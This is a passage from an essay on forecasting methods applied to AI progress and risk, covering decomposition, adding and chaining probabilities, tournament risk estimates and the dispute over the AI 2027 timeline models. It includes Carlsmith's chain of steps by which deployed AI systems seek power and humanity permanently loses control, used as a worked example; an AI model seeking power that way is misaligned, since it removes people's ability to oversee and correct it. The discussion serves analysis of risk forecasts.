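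The sum also assumes that each part would keep its growth rate if another part slowed down. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is true of algorithms and computation. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which improvements had produced that gain.

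They trained small language models with and without individual improvements and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same accuracy. The baseline was an LSTM, the kind of network researchers used for language before 2017, when the Transformer design behind today's language models appeared. Multiplying the separately measured gains gave a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM (1.3 orders of magnitude), but a model with all the improvements together was only 7.9 times as efficient (0.9 orders of magnitude). Some of the improvements evidently overlapped, so adding their separate gains in orders of magnitude counted the overlap twice.

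The Transformer's advantage also grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a low level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the amount of computation developers used in 2017 gave a factor of about 77.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 2023 and added published estimates for one improvement they had not tested, which together accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, both of which help more as models get larger. At small scales, all the improvements together gave less than a 100-fold gain.

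The computation used for notable models grew about fourfold a year over this period. Some of the apparent steady progress in algorithms may therefore result from that growth, as developers gained enough computation to benefit from ideas they already had. If so, adding the contributions of computation and algorithms gives the right total only while computation keeps growing at its usual rate.

Suppose computation adds 0.6 orders of magnitude a year and algorithms add 0.4, and half of the algorithmic gain depends on the growth of computation. If a shortage of chips or money halves the growth of computation, a forecaster who treats the two parts as independent expects 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. But the dependent half of the algorithmic gain also falls, from 0.2 to 0.1, so algorithms add only 0.3 and the real total is 0.6. After five years the forecast is too high by half an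 order of magnitude, a factor of about three. Growth in spending has to slow eventually, so a long forecast is likely to include such a slowdown.

Even the past rate of algorithmic progress depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each word. The efficiency advantage of these models over LSTMs of the same scale grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two. A forecaster who adds 63% a year on top of the growth in computation would therefore overstate progress for a developer that already uses Transformers.

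These results warrant caution, partly because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), far fewer than commercial systems have. The estimates for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation and are sensitive to how fast LSTMs improve with scale, which few researchers have studied. Ho and colleagues' total is also 6.5 times as large, and better training data might explain the difference. The analysis stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, so it cannot show how much recent progress in algorithms depends on scale.

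### Experiments on splitting a question

Psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested whether people estimate better when they answer a question in parts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. Half answered directly. The others estimated the parts, which the researchers then combined.

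For tobacco, the parts were the numbers of cigarette smokers, pipe smokers, cigar smokers and tobacco chewers, how much each group consumed, and the share of production that was exported. Combining them was mostly multiplication, but it also required adding up the four groups. In the direct version, 64% of answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% in the split version.

The 13 comparisons covered five questions and three groups of students. The split version was significantly more accurate in nine of them and less accurate in only one. Splitting helped most on the questions that students found hardest. It made almost no difference on the easiest question, the number of families in the country, where the typical direct answer was already within 40% of the truth.

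Later work complicated the advice. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) gave 280 people ten questions, all split into factors to be multiplied. The table shows the typical factor by which answers missed the true value, so 1 would be perfect.

| Quantity (United States unless stated) | True value | Direct answer | Split answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
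| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 47 |
| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10 | 20 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 34 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20 | 16 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17 | 10 |
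| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 46 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers and hurt with three of the four small ones. Only half of the differences were too large to put down to chance: the improvements for the coin, the area, the accidents and the wheat, and the much worse result for Argentine immigrants. The pattern fits MacGregor and Armstrong's hypothesis that splitting helps with numbers that are both very large and very uncertain. People have little feeling for such numbers. For example, the 1975 paper gave the number of postcards in a radio contest as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and later papers repeated the error.

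The immigration question shows how splitting can make an estimate worse. One of its parts was the population of the United States, which people typically got wrong by a factor of two. Their guesses about the parts varied as much as their guesses about the answer, so multiplying them compounded the errors. Even modest errors in the same direction build up. If two factors are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

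MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommended that, before using the method, forecasters ask a small group of people to estimate both the total and its parts, and see how much the answers vary. They advised forecasting the total directly if people disagree about the parts as much as about the total.

By that standard, the case for splitting AI forecasts is mixed. The computation needed to build AGI is an enormous and highly uncertain number, which favours splitting it. But at least one part of Epoch AI's Direct Approach, the slowdown factor for human judges, is about as uncertain as the answer. A benchmark's score next year is neither enormous nor very uncertain, so extrapolating it directly may work just as well.

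Splitting also made people less confident, which was an improvement. Those who answered directly gave themselves an average 39% chance of being within 10% of the truth, but only 11% of their answers were that close. Those who worked through the parts were still badly overconfident, giving themselves a 33% chance when 9% of their answers were that close. Splitting reduced very large errors but did not make precise answers more common.

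### Forecasting the parts or the total

Businesses face the same choice when they forecast sales. They can forecast sales of each product and add them up (bottom-up forecasting), or forecast total sales and divide them among the products (top-down forecasting). According to the OTexts textbook chapter *Single level approaches*, bottom-up forecasting loses no information, but data on individual products can be noisy and hard to model.

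Neither method is best in every case. The best entries in the M5 competition, which asked teams to forecast grocery sales, used the bottom-up method. Ma and Fildes questioned whether this result would hold in periods other than the one the organisers chose.

*The Sum and Its Parts*, by Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas, compared two ways of forecasting a total by judgement: forecasting it directly, or forecasting its parts and adding them up. Participants, mostly students, saw 80 periods of sales for two products and then forecast the next 30 periods, one at a time. Some forecast total sales, and others forecast sales of each product. The sales of the two products were independent, rose and fell together, or moved in opposite directions.

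| Relation between the products | Average error, total forecast directly | Average error, separate people forecast each product |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 89 | 83 |
| Rise and fall together | 124 | 112 |
| Move in opposite directions | 19 | 59 |

Forecasting each product separately and adding the results worked badly when the products moved in opposite directions. Customers who switch from one product to the other leave the total almost unchanged, so the total is easier to forecast than the parts. AI industry revenue could behave this way if customers mostly moved between OpenAI and Anthropic. A forecaster should then predict the two companies' combined revenue more accurately by forecasting it directly than by guessing which company will win the customers.

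Adding the parts helped most when the products' sales rose and fell together. People add more random error to their forecasts when a series is more erratic, and the total of two products that move together is very erratic. Two people who forecast one product each make separate random mistakes, which partly cancel even though the products' sales move together. When one person forecast both products, the improvement over a direct forecast of the total shrank from 10% to 3%, which could have been chance. An organisation that splits a forecast should therefore give the parts to different people.

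In all three cases, a simple formula that adjusts each forecast by a fixed share of the previous error would have been more accurate than the participants. In this experiment, the formula is equally accurate applied to the parts or to the total. The choice between them mattered only because people were inconsistent, as Dawes also found with admissions committees.

Splitting a quantity may also reduce wishful thinking. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes a study of a manufacturer that required its forecasters to break sales down into specific sources of demand. Forecasts became more accurate, and employees had less room to inflate them. An optimistic total is easier to challenge when the forecaster has to name the customers behind each part of it.

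A forecaster can combine a direct forecast of the total with forecasts of its parts. The forecasts of the parts seldom add up to the direct forecast, so statisticians have developed ways to adjust all of them until they do. *Forecast reconciliation* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2024) reviews these methods. Suppose the forecasts are 60 and 50 for the parts and 100 for the total. If all three have independent errors of the same typical size, the sum of 110 is less reliable than the direct forecast because it contains two errors. The best compromise gives the direct forecast twice as much weight as the sum, which puts the total at 103.3 and lowers each part by 3.3.

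*Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, reports that reconciliation has improved accuracy, mainly because it combines several forecasts of the same thing. The weight given to each forecast depends on how accurate it usually is, which a retailer can calculate from years of sales. A forecaster reconciling separate projections for AI chips, algorithms and spending with the trend in overall capability has only a few years of errors to learn from, and so must set the weights largely by judgement.

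## Adding the probabilities of separate causes

A forecaster can always add the revenues of separate companies, but can add the probabilities of separate causes only if the causes are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two can happen together. Two candidates cannot both win the same election, so if one has a 30% chance and the other 20%, the chance that one of them wins is 50%.

Suppose an event has three possible causes, with probabilities of 10%, 5% and 5%, and any one of them is enough to produce it. If no two can occur together, the probability of the event is 20%. If they are independent, more than one can occur, and adding their probabilities counts those cases more than once. The chance that none occurs is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.812, so the chance of at least one is 18.8%. If the two less likely causes only ever occur alongside the first, the total is 10%.

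The overlap is tiny when the probabilities are small but becomes very large as they increase. Three independent routes at 1% each add up to 3%, but the true total is 2.97%. At 50% each, they add up to 150%, but the true total is 87.5%.

Leaving out a cause makes the total too low. If unlisted causes have a combined 10% chance and are independent of the three listed, including them raises the total from 18.8% to 26.9%. As with quantities, the list therefore needs an entry for "other causes".

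### Why medians do not add up

A group's median probabilities for separate causes may not add up to its median for the total, even if every member's own estimates are consistent. Suppose three people consider three mutually exclusive causes. Each person gives 10% to a different cause and 1% to each of the other two. Everyone's total is 12%, so the median total is 12%, but the median for each cause is 1%, and those medians add up to 3%.

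Medians can also add up to too much. If each person rules out a different one of three causes and gives the other two 5% each, everybody's total is 10%, but the medians add up to 15%. Averages don't have this problem. In the first case, the average for each of the three causes is 4%, and these add up to 12%.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants which country would be the first to use a nuclear weapon against another nuclear power or its ally by 2030. The options were mutually exclusive and included other states, non-state groups and "this will not occur", so each person's answers should have added up to 100%. Superforecasters' medians for the possible attackers add up to 2.18%, but their median for "this will not occur" implies a 2.7% chance of an attack. For three general experts on existential risk, the sum is 5.69% and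 the implied chance is 4.8%.

### Extinction by cause in the tournament

The tournament defined extinction as a fall in the human population below 5,000, and a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked for the risk from each cause and, separately, for the total risk from all causes. The table gives the median estimates of these risks by 2100. The expert figure for each cause comes from specialists in that field. The experts' totals are from FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and the other figures are from summaries by Hadshar, FRI and Williams (*What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*).

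| Cause | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% | – | 0.05% | – |
| **Sum of the causes** | **0.47%** | **4.56%** | **7.98%** | **23.85%** |
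| **Any cause, asked separately** | **1%** | **6%** | **9.05%** | **20%** |

For extinction, the probabilities of the separate causes add up to less than half of the superforecasters' total and about three quarters of the experts'. An AI that released an engineered pathogen might count under both AI and engineered pathogens, but such double counting would make the sum too high, so it cannot explain the shortfall.

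Missing causes probably explain some of the gap. The list has no entry for human-made climate change or for weapons that nobody has invented yet. Some disasters also have several causes. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a war between great powers in the 2030s that combines biological, nuclear and automated weapons. A forecaster might include an even deadlier war of this kind in the total but not in the estimate for any one cause.

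But unlisted causes are a poor explanation for the superforecasters' answers about 2050. They gave a 0.3% chance of extinction by then. Their median estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and natural causes other than pathogens add up to 0.04%, and including their entire pathogen risk up to 2100 raises the total only to 0.05%. To account for the difference, unlisted causes would have to be more than four times as likely as all the listed ones together, even though the list includes the dangers that researchers worry about most.

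Using medians can't easily explain a gap that large either. FRI found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. If people's estimates were in the same order for every cause, the same person would be the median each time and the medians would add up exactly. On the question about nuclear attackers, the superforecasters' medians fell short by only a fifth.

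The remaining possibility, which Williams raises about pathogens, is that people answered the questions without connecting them. Biorisk experts and superforecasters gave fairly similar forecasts for laboratory leaks and attacks with biological weapons, but the experts' median for extinction from engineered pathogens was 100 times the superforecasters'. The experts may have failed to connect the overall risk with the routes to it, or they may have had other routes in mind. The pathogen figures are also weaker than the rest, because only seven biorisk experts answered the final round and participants gave their forecasts in a separate survey without written reasons. FRI set it up this way because it feared that discussion would spread dangerous ideas.

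People find it hard to state tiny probabilities consistently. Readers discussing FRI's announcement cited a survey of the public in which asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimated risk of extinction by six orders of magnitude. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect surprised the team, but expected it to be smaller among tournament participants.

The experts' probabilities for the separate causes of catastrophe add up to 23.9%, more than their 20% for catastrophe overall. One reason is that more than one catastrophe can happen in a century, so the sum counts some outcomes more than once. Correcting for this by treating the causes as independent lowers the figure only to 22.1%. Another likely reason is that the figures come from different people. A nuclear specialist who estimated the total may not agree with the AI specialists' 12% for AI.

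### How naming causes raises the estimate

In psychological experiments, the parts usually add up to more than the whole. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) explained this in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a level of support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

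s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

"Natural causes" and "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" describe the same deaths, but people judge the longer description more probable because it reminds them of more ways to die. The total rises further when they judge each cause separately and the probabilities are added.

In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen American death was due to various causes. The average answer for "natural causes" was 58%. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. When natural causes were divided into seven categories, the averages added up to 127%. The excess comes from the judgements themselves, because averaging consistent judgements would not create one, though taking their medians could.

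A higher total can be more accurate. More than 90% of American deaths had natural causes, so the total from the split into three was closer to the truth than the direct answer. The split into seven gave a total above 100%, which is impossible.

An "other" category does little to correct for causes people have forgotten. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start, ending in "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major branches, people raised their estimate for "all other problems" much less than they should have. A forecaster who lists only three routes to a disaster is likely to give too little probability to the routes left out.

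In the tournament's extinction figures, the probabilities of the separate causes added up to less than the total, whereas support theory seems to predict that they would add up to more. But Tversky and Koehler's categories always covered the whole event, and FRI's list did not. The theory therefore applies better to a forecaster who keeps subdividing one risk. Someone who thinks of ten separate ways that AI could cause a disaster will probably give a higher probability than someone who considers "AI disaster" as one item, even if neither has any new evidence.

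### Chains of necessary steps

When an event needs several things to happen, the forecaster multiplies their probabilities instead of adding them. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) to estimate the chance that AI systems would seek power and cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, which is a broader category than extinction. The argument covers systems with advanced abilities that make plans and understand what power would let them do. Each probability he multiplied assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

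| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, causing damage of perhaps over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
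| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The most common objection to such arguments comes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* discusses an August 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. Six stages at 50% each would give 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. That one result cannot prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky objects to the method, which can make almost anything look unlikely if the list of stages is long enough.

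He blames this mainly on using the wrong probabilities. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes him as saying that the probability for each later stage must assume a world in which every earlier stage succeeded. Someone who imagines Trump winning the early contests should also imagine having learned that Trump is more popular than expected.

Multiplying the probabilities of several stages as if they were independent can give a figure that is far too low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a candidate is far more popular than he looks. If he is, he has a 95% chance of getting through each of six stages, and if he isn't, he has a 25% chance. With no other information, his chance at any one stage is 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 25% = 39%. Multiplying six of these together gives 0.35%, but his chance of getting through all six is 0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.25⁶ = 14.7%, about 40 times higher. Each success makes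 it more likely that he is far more popular than he looks, so the correct probabilities for the six stages, given success in all the earlier ones, are 39%, 59%, 80%, 90%, 94% and 95%.

Defenders of the method reply that the example shows a fault in the inputs and leaves the multiplication intact. It is a theorem that

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

so a forecaster who allows for the dependence between the steps gets the right answer. Carlsmith stated his probabilities in this form, so nobody can dismiss his 5% just by pointing out that the steps are related.

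The reply is correct, but people may still be unable to supply the right probabilities. The last three in the example are 90% or more, and forecasters who have learned to avoid overconfidence hesitate to write such numbers down. The reference article *Multiple Stage Fallacy* describes a case from late March 2016, when prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of then getting through the convention. Without a market price, those figures would have sounded rash. Over six steps, a probability of 80% at each step gives 26% overall, while 90% gives 53%. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that the method gives systematically low answers even with conditional probabilities, though its author was only 75% confident that the post was largely correct.

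A chain of conditional probabilities leaves out every other route to the same result. Carlsmith's does not cover people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe, so his 5% is an estimate for only one of several possible causes.

The same reluctance to state extreme probabilities makes the combined probability of a list of alternative routes too high. If a forecaster names ten independent routes to a disaster and gives each 3% because anything lower feels dismissive, the probability of at least one occurring is 26%. At 0.3% each, it is 3%. Whether an argument uses a chain or a list can therefore affect the answer as much as the evidence does.

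Steps can also overlap. Astral Codex Ten divides extinction by AI into three steps: reaching human-level AI, the AI having the goal of killing everyone, and the AI succeeding. Some early systems may have bad goals but be too weak to do harm, so the probability of the third step depends on which system the second step refers to. If it refers to the first AI capable of killing everyone, the third step has a probability of 100% by definition. A forecaster who pictures a strong system at the second step and a weak one at the third will count the difficulty of killing everyone twice.

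### Checking a probability built from parts

It helps to write down the event's total probability before listing any causes, because the list will change how likely the event feels. The forecaster can then split the event in two different ways, add up the probabilities for each, and compare all three totals.

One useful way to split a risk is by a condition, such as whether AGI arrives by 2070. After the tournament, the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction by AI by 2100, and 1% if AGI arrives by 2070. Someone who holds both probabilities can put the chance of AGI by 2070 at no more than 22.5%, since a 1% risk multiplied by anything higher would exceed the total. With the AI experts' medians of 2% and 6%, the limit is one third. These medians may not match any one participant's answers, but someone who holds such a pair and also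 thinks AGI by 2070 is more likely than not has to revise at least one of the three probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster first gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. She then lists misuse at 4%, loss of control at 6%, accidents at 3% and other causes at 3%. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 15%. Finally, she estimates loss of control in steps, with a 60% chance that sufficiently advanced AI exists, a 30% chance that it seeks power if it exists, and a 40% chance that people then fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives a 7.2% chance of loss of control.

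The chain covers only one of the four causes, so she should compare it with her 6% for loss of control, which it roughly supports. She still has to reconcile her first answer of 10% with the 15% she gets by adding the four causes. She has a reason to move up from 10% if she finds that her first answer ignored accidents, and down from 15% if she finds that she counted some cases under both misuse and loss of control. If she settles on 12%, she can cut the probability of each cause by a fifth so that the four add up to the new total.

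## The judgement inside a model, and ways to combine the two

Critics of formal forecasting often object that a model is only its author's intuition presented as a calculation. One way to test this is to run the same model with different people's inputs. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute did so with the Direct Approach, Epoch AI's 2023 model of when developers will have enough computation for transformative AI. They ran it first with Epoch AI's inputs, then with forecasts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament wherever it included a relevant question.

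| | Epoch AI | Tournament experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $60 million | $35 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | 6% to 11% |
| **Median year for transformative AI** | **2036** | **2052** | **2065** |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 49% | 38% |
| Chance by 2070 | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Chance by 2100 | 80% | 74% | 66% |

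The tournament had not asked how much computation transformative AI requires, so every run used the same threshold. The growth in spending contributed most to the 29-year gap between the earliest and latest medians, followed closely by the rate of algorithmic progress. The participants' ranges for both lay entirely below Epoch AI's. The starting cost made very little difference to the gap.

Growth rates matter this much because they compound. After ten years, a cost of $60 million that grows by 60% a year reaches $6.6 billion, while a cost of $35 million that grows by 9% a year reaches $83 million.

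Epoch AI had extrapolated past trends, while the typical participant expected them to slow. Some teams wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, or that a shortage of data would keep models small. But Epoch AI also had to choose a range for the growth in spending, which it took from an analysis by Cottier. Cottier had estimated that the cost of a final training run grew about 3.1-fold a year from 2009 to 2022, much faster than the top of Epoch AI's range.

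Unlike pure intuition, these inputs can be checked. According to Epoch AI's later data, training computation grew about 3.6-fold a year from 2020 to 2025. If spending had grown by only 10% a year, each dollar would have had to buy 3.3 times as much computation as the year before, far more than it did. The participants' forecasts of spending growth were therefore much too low for those years. This is a good reason to prefer the 2036 run to the 2065 run, but it is not evidence about the threshold, which is the same in all the runs.

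Different inputs cannot explain the gap between the participants' direct answers and the model. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 and the experts gave 16%, while the model gave 53% and 65% with their own inputs. If a superforecaster with these figures thinks the model is either right or useless, she can give it at most a 7% chance (3.75/53) of being right, even if she gives transformative AI no chance when the model is useless.

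Part of the gap comes from the survey's demanding definition, a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. When asked about AGI instead, the superforecasters said 13% and the experts 25%, both still well below the model's estimate. Hadshar thinks the participants would probably reject the model's assumptions.

The experts' own answers were also inconsistent, giving such growth a 16% chance by 2070 but only a 10% chance by 2100. A model that calculates a probability for every year rules out this error, because its cumulative probability never falls as the deadline moves later.

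### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027* came with two timeline models, and a long public dispute about them shows how much judgement a model can contain. The models estimated when there would be a superhuman coder, an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published in 2025 by the computational physicist titotal, went through the code and argued that its basic structure had little justification. Eli Lifland, who helped build the models, checked the critique for factual errors and accepted several of its points.

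The simpler model extends METR's 80% time horizon until it reaches a threshold. Lifland set the threshold at ten years of work, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks. Each gave about a 40% chance to steady exponential growth and about 40% to a "superexponential" curve on which every doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months and each later one is shorter by a share α, then *n* doublings take

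(T/α) × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ)

months. The authors used 4.5 months for T and 0.1 for α, so the total can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings are needed. The table gives the wait until a horizon of ten years, counting 2,000 working hours a year.

| Horizon at the start | Doublings needed | Wait if doublings stay at 4.5 months | Wait if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
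| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 months | 41 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

On the superexponential curve, a starting ability 60 billion times lower delays the milestone by only eight months. A Reddit user confirmed the problem by running the published code with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035.

The date on this curve therefore depends almost entirely on T and α. The model uses a range for T but fixes α at 10%, with no explanation. In June 2025, Lifland released a version that adds uncertainty about α.

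The AI 2027 timelines forecast gave several reasons for expecting superexponential growth. One was that companies now release models sooner after training them. titotal replied that this would make public progress look faster than it was, which is a reason to expect slower growth, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that a person who can manage a one-month project needs little extra skill to manage a two-month one. That may be true of people, but AI systems learn from examples, and far fewer exist for long projects than for short ones.

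The model also fitted the past poorly. It assumed that AI speeds up AI research more as it improves. When titotal applied this assumption to past years, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two thirds faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. Lifland's June version replaced this part with a more complicated calculation.

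A better fit would not have settled which curve to use, because METR's record then had only 11 data points and titotal found two curves that matched them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other reached a time horizon of a few months.

The second model began with the research benchmark RE-Bench. The write-up fitted an S-curve to past scores, using a guessed ceiling, and calculated that AI would match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. But the forecasters each typed a range into the simulation instead of using that result, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. In reply to titotal's critique, Lifland said that the curve had "informed" these ranges and agreed to make the description clearer. The critique also needed a correction, because titotal had missed a table in the write-up that listed the ranges.

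The website also displayed a graph of the rising time horizon that neither model had produced. Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who were both involved in the scenario, plotted new systems on versions of the graph and presented the match as weak evidence for the forecast. Lifland later compared the graph with runs of the simulation and agreed that it was not representative.

Later results have supported the model's pace more than the critique. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. METR's original seven-month doubling time would have raised this to one hour by April 2026. Steady doublings every 4.5 months would have raised it to 2.2 hours, and the superexponential curve to 2.9 hours. The best measured horizon was about three hours. titotal had argued that a forecaster should estimate the long-run pace instead of the latest one, which would have made this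 forecast worse.

This does not show that the superexponential curve is right, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised the horizons of recent systems, and its measurements are too uncertain to distinguish 2.2 hours from 2.9. The curves differ far more by February 2028, when the steady one gives 64 hours and the superexponential one about 9,900 hours, or five years of work. The critique was mainly about which curve to use, and 14 months of data were not enough to settle it.

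### Drawing the curves by eye

If the shape of the curve is a guess, a forecaster could just draw it. In *Scribble-based forecasting and AI 2027*, the blogger dynomight argues that mathematics is most useful when something follows well-understood rules that interact in complicated ways. Climate is the standard example, because physicists know how air, ice and oceans behave but nobody can work out the combined effect in their head. The number of countries with nuclear weapons is the opposite case. It went from zero to nine in about 80 years, so a forecaster might guess 18 by 2105 and then adjust for politics. A simulation would have to include most of the world's politics to do better.

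By this test, the simpler *AI 2027* model gained little from being a model. It has no separate variables for money, chips and algorithms, and mostly forecasts how fast one trend line rises. dynomight thinks the mathematics even made the forecast look weaker than it was, because critics could attack technical details without giving a reason to expect METR's trend to slow.

The alternative was to plot METR's data and draw 50 curves by hand, each a plausible future. The share of curves that reach a threshold by a given year then serves as the probability.

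| 80% time horizon | 1 month | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curves that reach it by 2050 | 94% | 88% | 54% |
| 10th percentile | 2028.7 | 2029.5 | 2029.2 |
| Median | 2032.3 | 2034.8 | 2037.7 |
| 90th percentile | 2039.3 | 2041.4 | 2045.0 |

The table's 10th percentile date for a ten-year horizon is earlier than its date for a one-year horizon, even though a rising curve must reach one year before it reaches ten. The percentiles apparently cover only the curves that reach each threshold by 2050. Counting all 50 curves moves the median for a ten-year horizon from 2037 to between 2045 and 2050. The method is simple enough that a reader can notice this from the table alone.

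Forecasts drawn by eye are still subject to the usual biases. Starting from three hours in April 2026, a horizon that doubles every four months reaches one month of work (167 hours) in March 2028, before the 10th percentile of the drawn curves. Even if it doubles every seven months, it gets there in 2029, well before the median. Most of the curves therefore bend downwards soon after the data end, which is consistent with people's tendency to damp long-term trends. The 10th percentile also depends on only about five curves, so changing one of them can move it by months.

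### What explicit models gained and cost

The third claim in the case for quantitative forecasting is that people can inspect and correct an explicit model. The *AI 2027* dispute supports this. A physicist with no special knowledge of AI found the faults in about 300 lines of code, a stranger on Reddit reran it with an absurd input, and the authors changed the model within months. Nobody could have tested or corrected a bare forecast of "2028" in this way. The Direct Approach comparison was similarly useful because it traced a three-decade disagreement mainly to two measurable growth rates.

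Explicit predictions also let forecasters measure their own errors. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what happened and concluded that progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this to 75% with more data. The grade still depended on judgement, because the 65% came from grouping the predictions into categories, whereas a simple average of the individual predictions gave 75% and their median gave 84%.

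But correcting a model's mistakes does not necessarily improve its forecast. Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the timeline models. By November 2026 he and his colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at nearly all cognitive work before 2028. If they are right this time, correcting real mistakes moved his forecast in the wrong direction.

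False precision mainly harmed the scenario's readers. The choices that most influenced the dates were a 10% shortening that nobody had measured and ranges that the forecasters had entered by hand. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website in its first weeks, and very few of them can have read the code. They saw five research appendices, probability curves and a fitted S-curve, and could reasonably have concluded that data determined the dates. Forecasters can prevent much of this misunderstanding by labelling each input as measured, calculated or chosen, and by showing how much the result changes when they vary a chosen input.

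### Adjusting a model's output by hand

Forecasters often run a model and then change its answer. Businesses do this so regularly that researchers can test whether the changes help. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, studied more than 60,000 sales forecasts from four companies where staff could adjust a statistical program's figures. The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four.

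Large adjustments tended to help more than small ones, which often made forecasts worse. This is probably because people make large changes when they have specific information that the program lacks, such as a planned promotion or a lost customer, and make many small ones out of habit. Downward adjustments were also much more likely to help than upward ones. Upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that staff were optimistic about sales.

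An adjustment to a model's forecast reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the model's error. If a model forecasts sales of 100 and they turn out to be 120, any increase of less than 40 helps. An adjustment can therefore help even if its size is quite wrong, so it makes sense for forecasters to adjust the figure only when they are confident about the direction.

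The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their model's dates too, and Lifland and colleagues explain the changes they made in August 2026. Kokotajlo moved his date for an Automated Coder one month earlier, because progress at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027* would bring one in mid-2027. Lifland moved his later, partly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data might slow progress. He had done the same in 2025, when the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder and he chose 2030.

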